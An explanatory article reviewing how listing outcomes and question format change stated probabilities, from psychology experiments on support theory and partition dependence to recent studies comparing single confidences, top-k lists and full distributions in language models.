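# How the format of a question changes the probabilities that language models state

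## What psychologists found about listing outcomes, and the terms needed to test models

People give different probabilities for the same event when the list of possible outcomes changes. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may show it too, which matters because users ask them for probabilities and act on the answers.

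Suppose two users ask a model how likely it is that bad weather made a flight leave two hours late. The first gives "some other cause" as the only alternative. The second lists a missing crew, a mechanical fault, a late incoming aircraft and airport congestion as alternatives. The flight and the evidence are the same, so the probability for weather should be too. If the model tells the first user 57% and the second 48%, at least one of those numbers partly reflects the list. The stated probability may also depend on whether the user asks for one confidence, a ranked list of likely answers or a full distribution. Experiments on people suggest what to look for in a model and how to test for it.

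### A shortened list of car faults

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a tree for a car that will not start, with seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw a tree with three branches missing.

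A mechanic who noticed the gap would have moved every case from the missing branches into "all other problems". That entry is a catch-all option, which holds the probability of everything the list does not name. The catch-all grew by only half as much as it should have. The shortfall was much larger among people who were not mechanics, so expertise reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that the two lists produce incompatible answers. It does not show which list brings people closer to the real frequencies of car faults, and the longer list is not necessarily more accurate.

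People may make the catch-all too small because they forget causes that aren't listed, are unsure which heading a fault falls under, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) called these explanations availability, ambiguity and credibility. To separate them, they varied how credible the cover story was and observed separately which causes people could think of.

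### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

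Suppose that "weather" and "some other cause" each have a support of 4. The judged probability of weather is then 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. If "some other cause" is replaced with three named causes that cover the same possibilities, each with a support of 2, their supports add up to 6, and the judged probability of weather falls to 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40. The judgment changes without any new information about the flight, because naming the causes brings to mind evidence that the vague description did not. Psychologists call the vague description packed and the detailed one unpacked. The unpacking effect is the rise in an event's judged probability when someone names its parts.

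Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory in 1997. They proposed that an unpacked description has at least as much support as the packed one, but may have less than the sum of its parts when people judge each part alone. "Homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which has no more than the total for the two kinds of homicide judged separately. In the flight example, the unpacked alternative can therefore have support anywhere from 4 to 6, which puts the probability of weather between 0.50 and 0.40.

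The formula has a consequence that makes it easy to test. With two hypotheses, the judgment of A against B and the judgment of B against A share the same denominator:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1.

The theory therefore predicts complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. With three or more hypotheses, each judgment has its own denominator. Suppose there are four possible causes, each with a support of 2, and people judge each one against "not this cause". If they gave the other three causes their full support, each answer would be 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25, and the four answers would sum to 1. If the packed phrase "not this cause" carries only half of that support, each answer becomes 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40, and the sum is 1.60. This pattern is called subadditivity, which means that people judge the whole less probable than the sum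 of their separate judgments of its parts.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested the prediction on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. For each question, participants read that a student was certainly majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, learned one course the student had taken, and judged the probability of one of the majors. The researchers scattered the questions and changed the students' names to make it hard to see which four answers belonged together. They also told participants in the instructions that giving a major 35% meant giving the other majors 65%. Even so, only 7 of the 115 people had answers that summed to 100% or less.

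The size of the excess also depended on the evidence. Courses in statistics and Western civilization, which a separate group had rated as closely related to all four majors, produced larger sums than courses in physics and French literature. Probability theory does not allow this, since evidence that makes one major more likely must make another less likely. Koehler and colleagues explained it by assuming that people discount "some other major" more when the major in question has more support. Their rule is w = 1 − b·s(A), where w is the share of the alternatives' support that people count, s(A) is the support for the major in question, and b is a positive constant. With b = 0.1 and four majors that each have a support of 2, w is 0.8 and the four answers sum to about 1.18. If each major has a support of 6 instead, the sum is about 1.82. A single-question test for subadditivity could therefore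 find a large or a small effect depending on how much evidence the question offers for every option.

Koehler and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found the same pattern in physicians and options traders, whose work requires such judgments. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read case descriptions and judged the probability of each possible diagnosis. The totals exceeded 100% in all three cases, whether people answered on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or both. The excess was larger when the list named the diagnoses in the "other" category.

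Unpacking does not always raise the judged probability, though. Calling someone "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" can help people think of lawyers, but when the named examples are rare, people may search for cases that are hard to find. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, point to experiments in which unpacking with rare examples lowered the judged probability, contrary to support theory's inequality. A test should therefore use common examples as well as rare ones.

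### The pull towards equal shares

In the fault-tree experiment, the mechanics divided 100 cases, so their answers had to add up to 100 whichever tree they saw. The researchers could see the error only by comparing answers for one tree with answers for the other. A partition is a division of the possibilities into outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Partition dependence is a change in an event's judged probability when the same possibilities are partitioned differently.

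Wording alone can suggest a partition. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event. The first suggests two outcomes, hotter or not, so an even split would give Sunday 1/2, while the second suggests seven days, so an even split would give it 1/7. Across four studies, people's answers leaned towards the probability their wording suggested. A starting probability of 1/n for each of n outcomes is the even-split prior, which psychologists call the ignorance prior.

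Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving each listed outcome an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found this bias both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They concluded that forgotten causes, ambiguous categories and hints about what the experimenter wants could not fully account for the bias.

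A simple way to write the idea down is a weighted average:

judged probability = λ × (probability from the evidence) + (1 − λ) × 1/n.

The weight on the evidence, λ, is between 0 and 1. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a linear combination of this kind. Suppose the evidence about the late flight points to a 60% chance that weather delayed it, and λ is 0.7. With two outcomes on the list, the judgment is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.57. With five outcomes, it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1/5 = 0.48. Each full set of answers sums to one, so checking the total would not reveal a problem with either set.

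People's tendency to split probability evenly among the listed branches also explains much of the fault-tree result. On the full tree, an even split gives the three removable branches 3/7 of the cases, or 43 in 100. When those branches are removed, "all other problems" should gain all 43, but an even split raises its share only from 1/7 to 1/4, a gain of 11 in 100. This shortfall is larger the more a person relies on the even split.

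Relying on a prior is reasonable in itself. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* (Wakker, 2013) describes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule for learning from experience as an average of a prior probability and the observed frequency, with the prior counting as a fixed number of imaginary observations. If the prior counts as five observations and weather caused 12 of the last 20 delays, an even split over five causes gives weather a probability of (1 + 12) / 25 = 0.52. After 200 delays with the same proportion, the probability is 0.59 and the prior hardly matters, which agrees with the finding that knowledge weakens the bias. But an even split over two outcomes would have given 0.58 after the first 20 delays, so even this rule depends on the partition when evidence is scarce. A further paper by See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) addresses the role of expertise and confidence.

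The original experiments were small. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of them with 603 Americans. Each person answered questions in only one of two wordings, "will it or won't it" or "which one will it be".

| Event | Even split under each wording | Mean answer, "will it or won't it" | Mean answer, "which one will it be" |
|---|---|---|---|
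| Sunday is the hottest day at O'Hare Airport | 50% and 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a league's scoring title (seven teams) | 50% and 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50% and 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The week's warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| A described applicant gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, including the one on the weekday question, where the longer list should raise the answer. The difference on the stock question was not reliable, and the difference on the sports question was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Effects were also smaller than in 2003. On the weekday question, the gap between the groups fell from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.48. On the job question, the wording moved the average by 12 points even though people could base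 their answers on a passage from a recommendation letter and the fact that the firm would hire 10 of 100 applicants.

The effect of wording on choices did not replicate. In 2003, 23% of people who read the two-outcome wording preferred a bet on one stock to a sure $10, compared with 11% of those who read the other wording. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists it as mixed. Partition dependence in people seems real, but it is modest and varies from question to question.

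### Anchoring

Mentioning a number before asking a question can also change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) named this effect anchoring in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. In their best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65.

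People can anchor on their own partial calculations. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. In Fox and Clemen's account of equal shares, people likewise start from 1/n and adjust too little. A tester can remove an anchoring number from a question, but any question about a set of outcomes has to partition it in some way.

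Surveys of experts face both problems. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues studied questionnaires with several possible anchors and found that anchoring persisted even when they designed the questions carefully. They recommend estimating the bias with a statistical model and correcting the answers afterwards.

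### Noise as a rival explanation

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) derives sums above one without any of these accounts, from random error in a person who otherwise follows probability theory. In this model, the person estimates the probability of an event by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. Each episode has a small probability d of being misread, so the person may count an event that was absent or miss one that was present.

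One might expect such errors to cancel out, but they do not. Suppose that 10 of 100 remembered delays involved weather and that d is 0.05. On average the judge misses half of one real weather delay and wrongly counts 4.5 of the 90 others, for an estimate of 14%. In general the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP,

where P is the error-free judgment. Rare events come out too high and common ones too low. Add up n separate judgments of outcomes that together are certain, and the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d. For two outcomes that is exactly one. For five outcomes and d = 0.05 it is 1.15. Noise alone thus reproduces both complementarity and subadditivity, and asking again and averaging the answers would not help, because the average itself has shifted.

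Costello and Watts's formula, P + d − 2dP, can be rewritten as (1 − 2d) × P + 2d × 1/2, a weighted average of the error-free judgment and one half. A prior split evenly between "yes" and "no" gives the same expression. The two accounts therefore predict identical averages on separate yes-or-no questions, so a total above one cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished by regrouping the outcomes, because the formula has no term for the number of days a question brings to mind and so cannot by itself explain why "hottest day" and "hotter than any other day" produce different answers.

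Costello and Watts tested the noise model with a rule of probability theory. For any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. The model predicts that this expression will also average zero when calculated from people's estimates, because the errors in the four estimates cancel even though each estimate is biased. In their experiments, the average was very close to zero, which would not be expected if people used unrelated rules of thumb for the four questions.

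Zhu and colleagues' model, the Bayesian sampler, produces the same averages by assuming that people recall or imagine a handful of cases, then hedge as if they had also seen a few extra successes and failures. For example, someone who has seen a single throw, which knocked a coconut off its stand, would estimate a success rate of 2/3 after adding one extra case of each kind, whereas raw counting gives 100%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) gives the amount by which the separately judged probabilities of n outcomes exceed 1 in total as (n − 2)β / (N + 2β), where N is the number of imagined cases and β the number of extra cases of each kind. With N = 8 and β = 1, the probabilities of five outcomes sum to 1.30. Zhu and colleagues consider the hedging worthwhile because a judge with few cases to draw on gains accuracy, though the answers become less consistent.

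All of these models imply that the probabilities people give to a statement and its negation sum to one on average, but people's judgments do not always fit this. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates an average sum of 0.916 from an earlier experiment on conditional probabilities. It calls this result subadditivity, as some of the literature does for sums below one, although support theory uses the word for sums above one.

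### Coherence, calibration and the scores

A set of probabilities is coherent if its members do not contradict each other, and calibrated if they match how often the events happen. The three scores in the table compare stated probabilities with what happened.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The probabilities agree with the axioms of probability theory | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three exclusive outcomes that cover every case are coherent; 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are not |
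| Calibration | Stated probabilities agree with how often the events turn out true | Of 100 answers given at 0.80, 80 are correct |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between confidence and share correct over bins of similar confidence, weighted by bin size; 0 is best | 60 answers at 0.90 with 48 correct and 40 answers at 0.60 with 24 correct: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06 |
| Brier score | The average squared difference between the probability and the result, coded 1 or 0; lower is better | A probability of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not |
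| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is best | Correct answers at 0.9 and 0.7, wrong ones at 0.8 and 0.4: 3 of the 4 pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |

The usual argument for coherence, from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose someone states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and will pay those prices for tickets worth $1 each. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever happens. Wakker objects that prices may reflect caution about money as well as belief. A person might value a million-dollar bet on an event at $300,000, and a bet against it at the same amount, while thinking both equally likely to win. This objection matters much less when people state probabilities directly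 than when probabilities are inferred from their bets.

Coherence does not guarantee calibration. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain 0.5 and no rain 0.5 every day is coherent but badly wrong. However, if probabilities over a partition consistently sum to more than one, they must be too high on average, even before any result is known. For example, four answers that sum to 1.60 average 0.40, but exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, a rate of 0.25.

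The same set of answers can also score well on one measure and badly on another. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always states 0.70 has an expected calibration error of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5, because the stated probability is the same for right and wrong answers. Halving every stated probability does not change AUROC but can make calibration much worse. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so a poor score does not show which is at fault. For questions with several outcomes, Brier's original version adds the squared differences over all of them, so its scores are not comparable with those from the version that uses a single stated probability.

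### Written probabilities and token probabilities

The only way to get a probability from a person is to ask for it, but there are two ways, called readouts, to get one from a language model. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Asked whether weather delayed the flight, yes or no, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.90 as the next token, "no" 0.08 and everything else 0.02. The 0.90 is a first-token probability. Asked for a percentage, the same model might write "70%", which is its stated confidence. Many papers call this verbalized confidence.

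The two numbers can differ because the first measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a particular word. Part of the 0.02 may belong to replies that open with "Probably". The model also has a token probability for "70", which is the chance that it writes that numeral and does not directly describe the weather.

The readouts also differ in whether the probabilities of the options can total more than one. At a single step, the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one by construction, so the probabilities of four option letters in one question cannot total more than one. The total can exceed one if each option is posed as a separate yes-or-no question, or if the model writes out the probabilities as numbers.

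## Choosing between one confidence, a top-k list and a full distribution

A question can ask a model to state a probability for only the answer it gives, for its k most likely answers (a top-k list), or for every possible answer (a full distribution), in which case the probabilities must sum to one. The choice of format can change the stated confidence a great deal, even when the model gives the same answer each time.

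### One question in three formats

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, show the difference with a multiple-choice question about what advertising regulators forbid. It has nine options, A to I, for completing the same sentence. In option I, adverts must not encourage unsafe practices, cause distress or fear, or give serious offence. Option H has "wants" instead of "distress" and "trivial" instead of "serious". The prompts in the table are shortened.

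| Format | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence | Give your final answer and your confidence in it, from 0 to 1. | I: 0.98 |
| Top-k list, k = 2 | Give your two best guesses and the probability of each. | I: 0.95; H: 0.35 |
| Full distribution | Give every option a probability. The probabilities must sum to 1. | 0.60 for I, 0.15 for E, 0.10 for H, 0.05 for B and 0.02 for each of the other five |

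The model chose option I in every format. When it had to give only one confidence, it could ignore the other eight options, and it dismissed them all together in its written reasoning. When it had to give two guesses, it gave 0.95 to I and 0.35 to H, although only one option can be right and 0.95 for I leaves at most 0.05 for H. The distribution prompt rules out both problems, because every option needs a number and the numbers have to add up to 1.

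Even when the probabilities sum to one, 0.60 may not be the right confidence. The model's first full draft summed to 1.15. It then cut the five weakest options from 0.05 to 0.02 each and left the top option at 0.60, so correcting the total did not test the probability that matters most. Listing nine options might also pull the top probability towards 1/9, as it does when people are given such lists.

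Nobody can list every possible answer to an open-ended question. Wang, Ma and Liu asked for fewer than five candidates plus "none of the above". For the late flight, a valid answer would be weather 0.55, a late incoming aircraft 0.20, a missing crew 0.10 and none of the above 0.15.

### Early tests of listing more guesses

Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced the top-k list for language models in 2023. The idea came from psychology, where asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe can correct a biased judgment. They tried lists of two and four guesses, and the longer list did not consistently improve the results. They also found that chat models' stated confidences were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

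In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eight datasets. The results are dated, but they show the problem that later formats are meant to fix. When asked for one confidence, the models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, whether they were right or wrong. No prompt was best in every case. The top-k list ranked first for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 gained most consistently from self-probing, where the model judges an answer in a fresh conversation.

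With GPT-3.5, the top-k list had a calibration error of 0.167 on professional law questions, compared with 0.397 for a single confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the list did worse, at 0.196 compared with 0.101. Part of the difference may come from reasoning, because only the single-confidence prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning can improve calibration simply by making more answers right. GPT-4 reached an error of 0.064 on GSM8K by solving 93.6% of the problems and stating 100% confidence every time, so its confidence didn't show which answers were wrong.

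### A direct comparison of the formats

Wang, Ma and Liu's comparison is better controlled because all three of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used three multiple-choice ("closed-set") datasets: MedQA (1,273 medical exam questions), MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions on many subjects) and MedXpertQA (2,450 much harder medical questions). They also used two "open-set" datasets, which offered no answer options: 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 644 clinical cases from MedCaseReasoning that GPT-5 could solve. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, they randomly sampled up to 1,000 questions per dataset to limit costs.

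The top-k list always had two guesses. For the list and the distribution, the researchers treated the answer with the highest probability as the model's answer and scored only that probability. The table shows the expected calibration error.

| Model | Closed-set: one confidence | Closed-set: top-2 | Closed-set: distribution | Open-set: one confidence | Open-set: top-2 | Open-set: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
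| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

The distribution had the lowest error in every row, and accuracy barely changed. GPT-4.1 answered 72.0% of the closed-set questions correctly with one confidence and 71.4% with a distribution. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.648 to 0.760. For the small Qwen3-4B, AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670. The small model improved mostly by stating lower confidence on all its answers, which helps a model that is usually too confident but does little to show which answers to check.

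The averages give each dataset equal weight, so the hardest one has a large influence. GPT-4.1's calibration error on MedXpertQA fell from 0.564 with one confidence to 0.290 with a distribution. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 0.172 to 0.045, but on MedQA it rose from 0.053 to 0.073. On MedQA, the distribution had the largest error of the three formats for four of the six models tested without extra training. Those four were right on 81% to 94% of the questions, so giving probability to the alternatives probably pushed their confidence below their accuracy.

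The pattern also holds, though more weakly, for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that produces a long chain of thought before it answers. Its average calibration error over the five datasets was 0.154 with one confidence, 0.143 with two guesses and 0.104 with a distribution. Most of the improvement again came from MedXpertQA. On HotpotQA, the error was almost the same with one confidence (0.084) and a distribution (0.082), but higher with two guesses (0.137).

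Asking Qwen3-4B for more guesses on MMLU-Pro questions did not make it as well calibrated as asking for a full distribution. Its calibration error was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with as many guesses as there were options, compared with 0.091 with a distribution. The longest list also reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 69.5%.

A reply that gives a full distribution uses more tokens than one that gives a single confidence, but it can take less computation overall for someone who plans to ask the same question many times. Wang, Ma and Liu had models answer each MMLU-Pro question up to 16 times and added up the confidence that each answer received. Asking for a distribution matched the best Brier score of the strongest alternative with about a sixth of the computation. Weighting answers by a single confidence did worse than counting how often each answer appeared.

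### Which part of the prompt makes the difference

The distribution prompt requires all the plausible answers, a catch-all option and probabilities that add up to one. Wang, Ma and Liu removed each requirement separately. They also let the model write any numbers and then normalized them, dividing each by their total. In the advertising example, normalizing 0.95 and 0.35 gives 0.73 and 0.27. The table again shows the expected calibration error.

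| Prompt | Qwen3-4B, closed-set | Qwen3-4B, open-set | GPT-4.1, closed-set | GPT-4.1, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.202 | 0.331 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| No catch-all option | not applicable | 0.501 | not applicable | 0.126 |
| No sum-to-one rule | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| No sum-to-one rule, then normalized by hand | 0.145 | 0.302 | 0.109 | 0.125 |

Listing all the options is not enough on its own. Without the sum-to-one rule, Qwen3-4B did no better on closed-set questions than with two guesses (0.391 against 0.393). Without a catch-all, a model must divide the whole probability among the candidates it has listed, even if all of them are doubtful. On HotpotQA, removing the catch-all raised Qwen3-4B's error from 0.322 to 0.594. GPT-4.1's error rose only from 0.170 to 0.211, perhaps because its candidates included the right answer more often.

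Normalizing by hand looks better than the full prompt in three of the four columns, but the closed-set gains come entirely from MedXpertQA. Models gave many options similar scores on those questions, and dividing by the large total brought the top score down towards their low accuracy. GPT-4.1's error fell from 0.290 to 0.115 on MedXpertQA but rose from 0.045 to 0.129 on MMLU-Pro. Normalizing by hand also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart on open-set questions, where GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.674. Anyone who uses this method should therefore test it on questions as hard as the ones they care about.

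Wang, Ma and Liu tried a longer prompt that told the model to consider other approaches and list its uncertainties but still asked for only one confidence. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.301 on HotpotQA and 0.349 on MedCaseReasoning, worse than with the short single-confidence prompt. Having to assign probabilities to alternatives seems to matter more than being told to consider them.

### Does training remove the difference?

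A model might do equally well in any format if it practised stating its confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu tested this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a high reward. They used a reward that Damani and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2025:

r = y − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.04 at 0.2, so the model gains by being right and by admitting doubt when it is wrong. A distribution that did not sum to one earned −1.

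The researchers trained three small models on one dataset of each kind, MedQA and HotpotQA. After training, the formats differed much less on questions from those datasets. Qwen3-4B's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.054 with one confidence, 0.045 with two guesses and 0.029 with a distribution. Llama-3.2-3B did best on MedQA when it stated one confidence.

Trained models still did clearly better with the distribution on datasets that their training did not include. Qwen3-4B's errors, in the same order of formats, were 0.174, 0.155 and 0.052 on MMLU-Pro and 0.454, 0.260 and 0.156 on MedCaseReasoning. Qwen3-8B, which started without any instruction training, often gave several candidates the same probability as a side effect of the training. On MedCaseReasoning, it was right 24.5% of the time with a distribution and 26.4% with one confidence.

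### Problems that lead to a single answer

The distribution did worst on mathematics. On the text-only competition problems in OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B solved 73.4% with one confidence, 68.4% with two guesses and 67.0% with a distribution. The calibration errors were 0.239, 0.281 and 0.305 respectively. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that the steps of a mathematical solution are usually either right or wrong, so a model has no natural set of rival answers to compare and has to invent some to fill the list.

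Reinforcement learning on 2,359 problems from another maths dataset mostly repaired this. When the trained model gave a distribution, its accuracy rose to 74.0% and its calibration error fell to 0.205, slightly better than the 0.229 for a trained model that gave one confidence. An off-the-shelf model may not have had this training. For a calculation, users can let the model solve the problem first and ask for a confidence afterwards, so that the request for alternatives does not interfere with the solution.

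### A separate question for each outcome

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) found a case where asking for the whole distribution was the weaker method. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, depend on each other. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. The researchers gave language models the structure of 80 published networks and asked for the probabilities in the tables.

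With one prompt, the researchers asked for a whole distribution at once, such as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). With the other, they asked about each state in a separate query and then normalized the answers. If a model gave lung cancer 0.30 and no lung cancer 0.90, for example, they would divide both by their sum, 1.20, to get 0.25 and 0.75.

They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the results with the published tables. For a published distribution p and an estimate q, this is usually the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the states, and it is zero when the two match. If the published distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an estimate of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.03 and an even split scores 0.30. The separate questions had a lower median divergence and less spread for all eight models except DeepSeek-V3. Five of the eight models date from 2024, so much of this result describes older models.

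Nafar and colleagues suggest two reasons why asking for a whole distribution is less accurate than asking about each state separately. The model writes the numbers in sequence, so a poor first number can distort the rest, and a prompt that covers every state may be too complicated. Separate questions avoid both problems but need one query per state. The researchers recommend them when accuracy matters most and consider the whole distribution a substitute that takes less computation. They also found that leaving out the written reasoning, which reduces the computation for either method, did not change the overall results.

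This is consistent with the results on question answering, where the distribution beat a confidence stated for one answer only. In the network study, separate questions covered every alternative, and normalizing made the probabilities sum to one. Most variables in that study also had only two or three states, while the advertising question had nine options. Wang, Ma and Liu did not ask about each option in a separate query, so we don't know whether that would have beaten the distribution.

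The studies also scored different things. An exam option is either right or wrong, and Wang, Ma and Liu's main results depend only on the probability of the model's top answer, so a model could divide the remaining probability badly among the other options without lowering its score. A network table contains a probability for every state, such as a 20% chance that a smoker develops cancer, and an error in any of them affects the score. But these target probabilities come from published models of the world, which can be wrong, and the language models may have seen them in training.

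A user who needs the whole distribution may also have a little data. Nafar and colleagues combined the two by counting the model's probability q as α imaginary observations:

(αq + c) / (α + n),

where c is the number of real observations of the outcome and n is the total number of observations. This is the same kind of average as Carnap's rule, with the model's answer in place of an even split. GPT-4o's probabilities combined with three sampled cases came closer to the published networks than the model's probabilities alone, and closer than frequencies from 30 cases.

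### Questions with several correct answers

Requiring the probabilities of the answers to sum to one makes sense only if exactly one of the answers can be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache, where acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both correct. A model can consistently give acetaminophen a probability of 0.97 and ibuprofen 0.95, although the total is 1.92.

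In general, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each listed answer is correct, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = the expected number of correct answers on the list.

The probabilities in a list must total one only when the list is certain to contain exactly one correct answer. If six listed answers are all certain to be correct, their probabilities should total six. Scaling that total down to one would give each answer a probability of about 0.17.

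Wang, Ni and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. For example, they asked for one person who received a certain award between two years, and widened the range of years to make more answers correct. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, correctly answered 48.0% of the questions with one correct answer and 61.7% of those with six. Although it was right more often on the questions with six, it was less confident on them. When it gave a single confidence, the average fell slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%. When it gave a top-k list, its confidence fell from 81.9% to 56.9%, probably because it divided probability among the correct answers as if only one could be right.

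Dividing confidence among several correct answers makes confidences hard to compare across questions. When the researchers mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers, the AUROC of the top-k list fell from 0.607 to 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. They did not test a stated distribution, but requiring its probabilities to sum to one would force the same division.

The researchers' own method has the model answer several times and adds up the token probabilities of the different answers, because they see disagreement between good answers as no reason for doubt. Its AUROC was 0.767 on the mixed questions. When they normalized the probabilities before adding them, the total was one for every question, so it no longer reflected what the model knew and AUROC fell to exactly 0.5.

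A user can often reword the question so that only one answer is right. Bad weather and a missing crew may both have delayed the same flight, so "What caused the delay?" can have more than one right answer. "What was the main cause?" comes much closer to having only one. If several answers should count, it is better to ask for the probability that each one is correct, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1.

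### When the model judges its own answer

All three formats ask the model to judge an answer that it has just written or is about to write. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether it matters that the answer is the model's own. In a chat model's input, markers separate the user's text from the assistant's (the model's own). The researchers showed models a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct.

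The researchers tested six open-weight models on the four-option questions of the MMLU knowledge test. When the models stated confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for an answer in the assistant's turn than for the same answer in the user's turn. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. It averaged 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the token "true", and 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a gap of 11 points for percentages.

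The researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including options the model would not have chosen, so the extra confidence does not depend on the model having had good reasons for picking the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats text in its own turn as a sign that it was confident, since it would otherwise have written something else. If models mainly tended to agree with the user, they would have given higher confidence to answers in the user's turn. For percentages, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain part of that gap.

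Presenting the answer as the user's text reduced the calibration error for percentages by 0.179 on average but did not remove the overconfidence. The four confidences for one question should total 100%, but their sum averaged between 135% and 243% depending on the method, compared with 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn.

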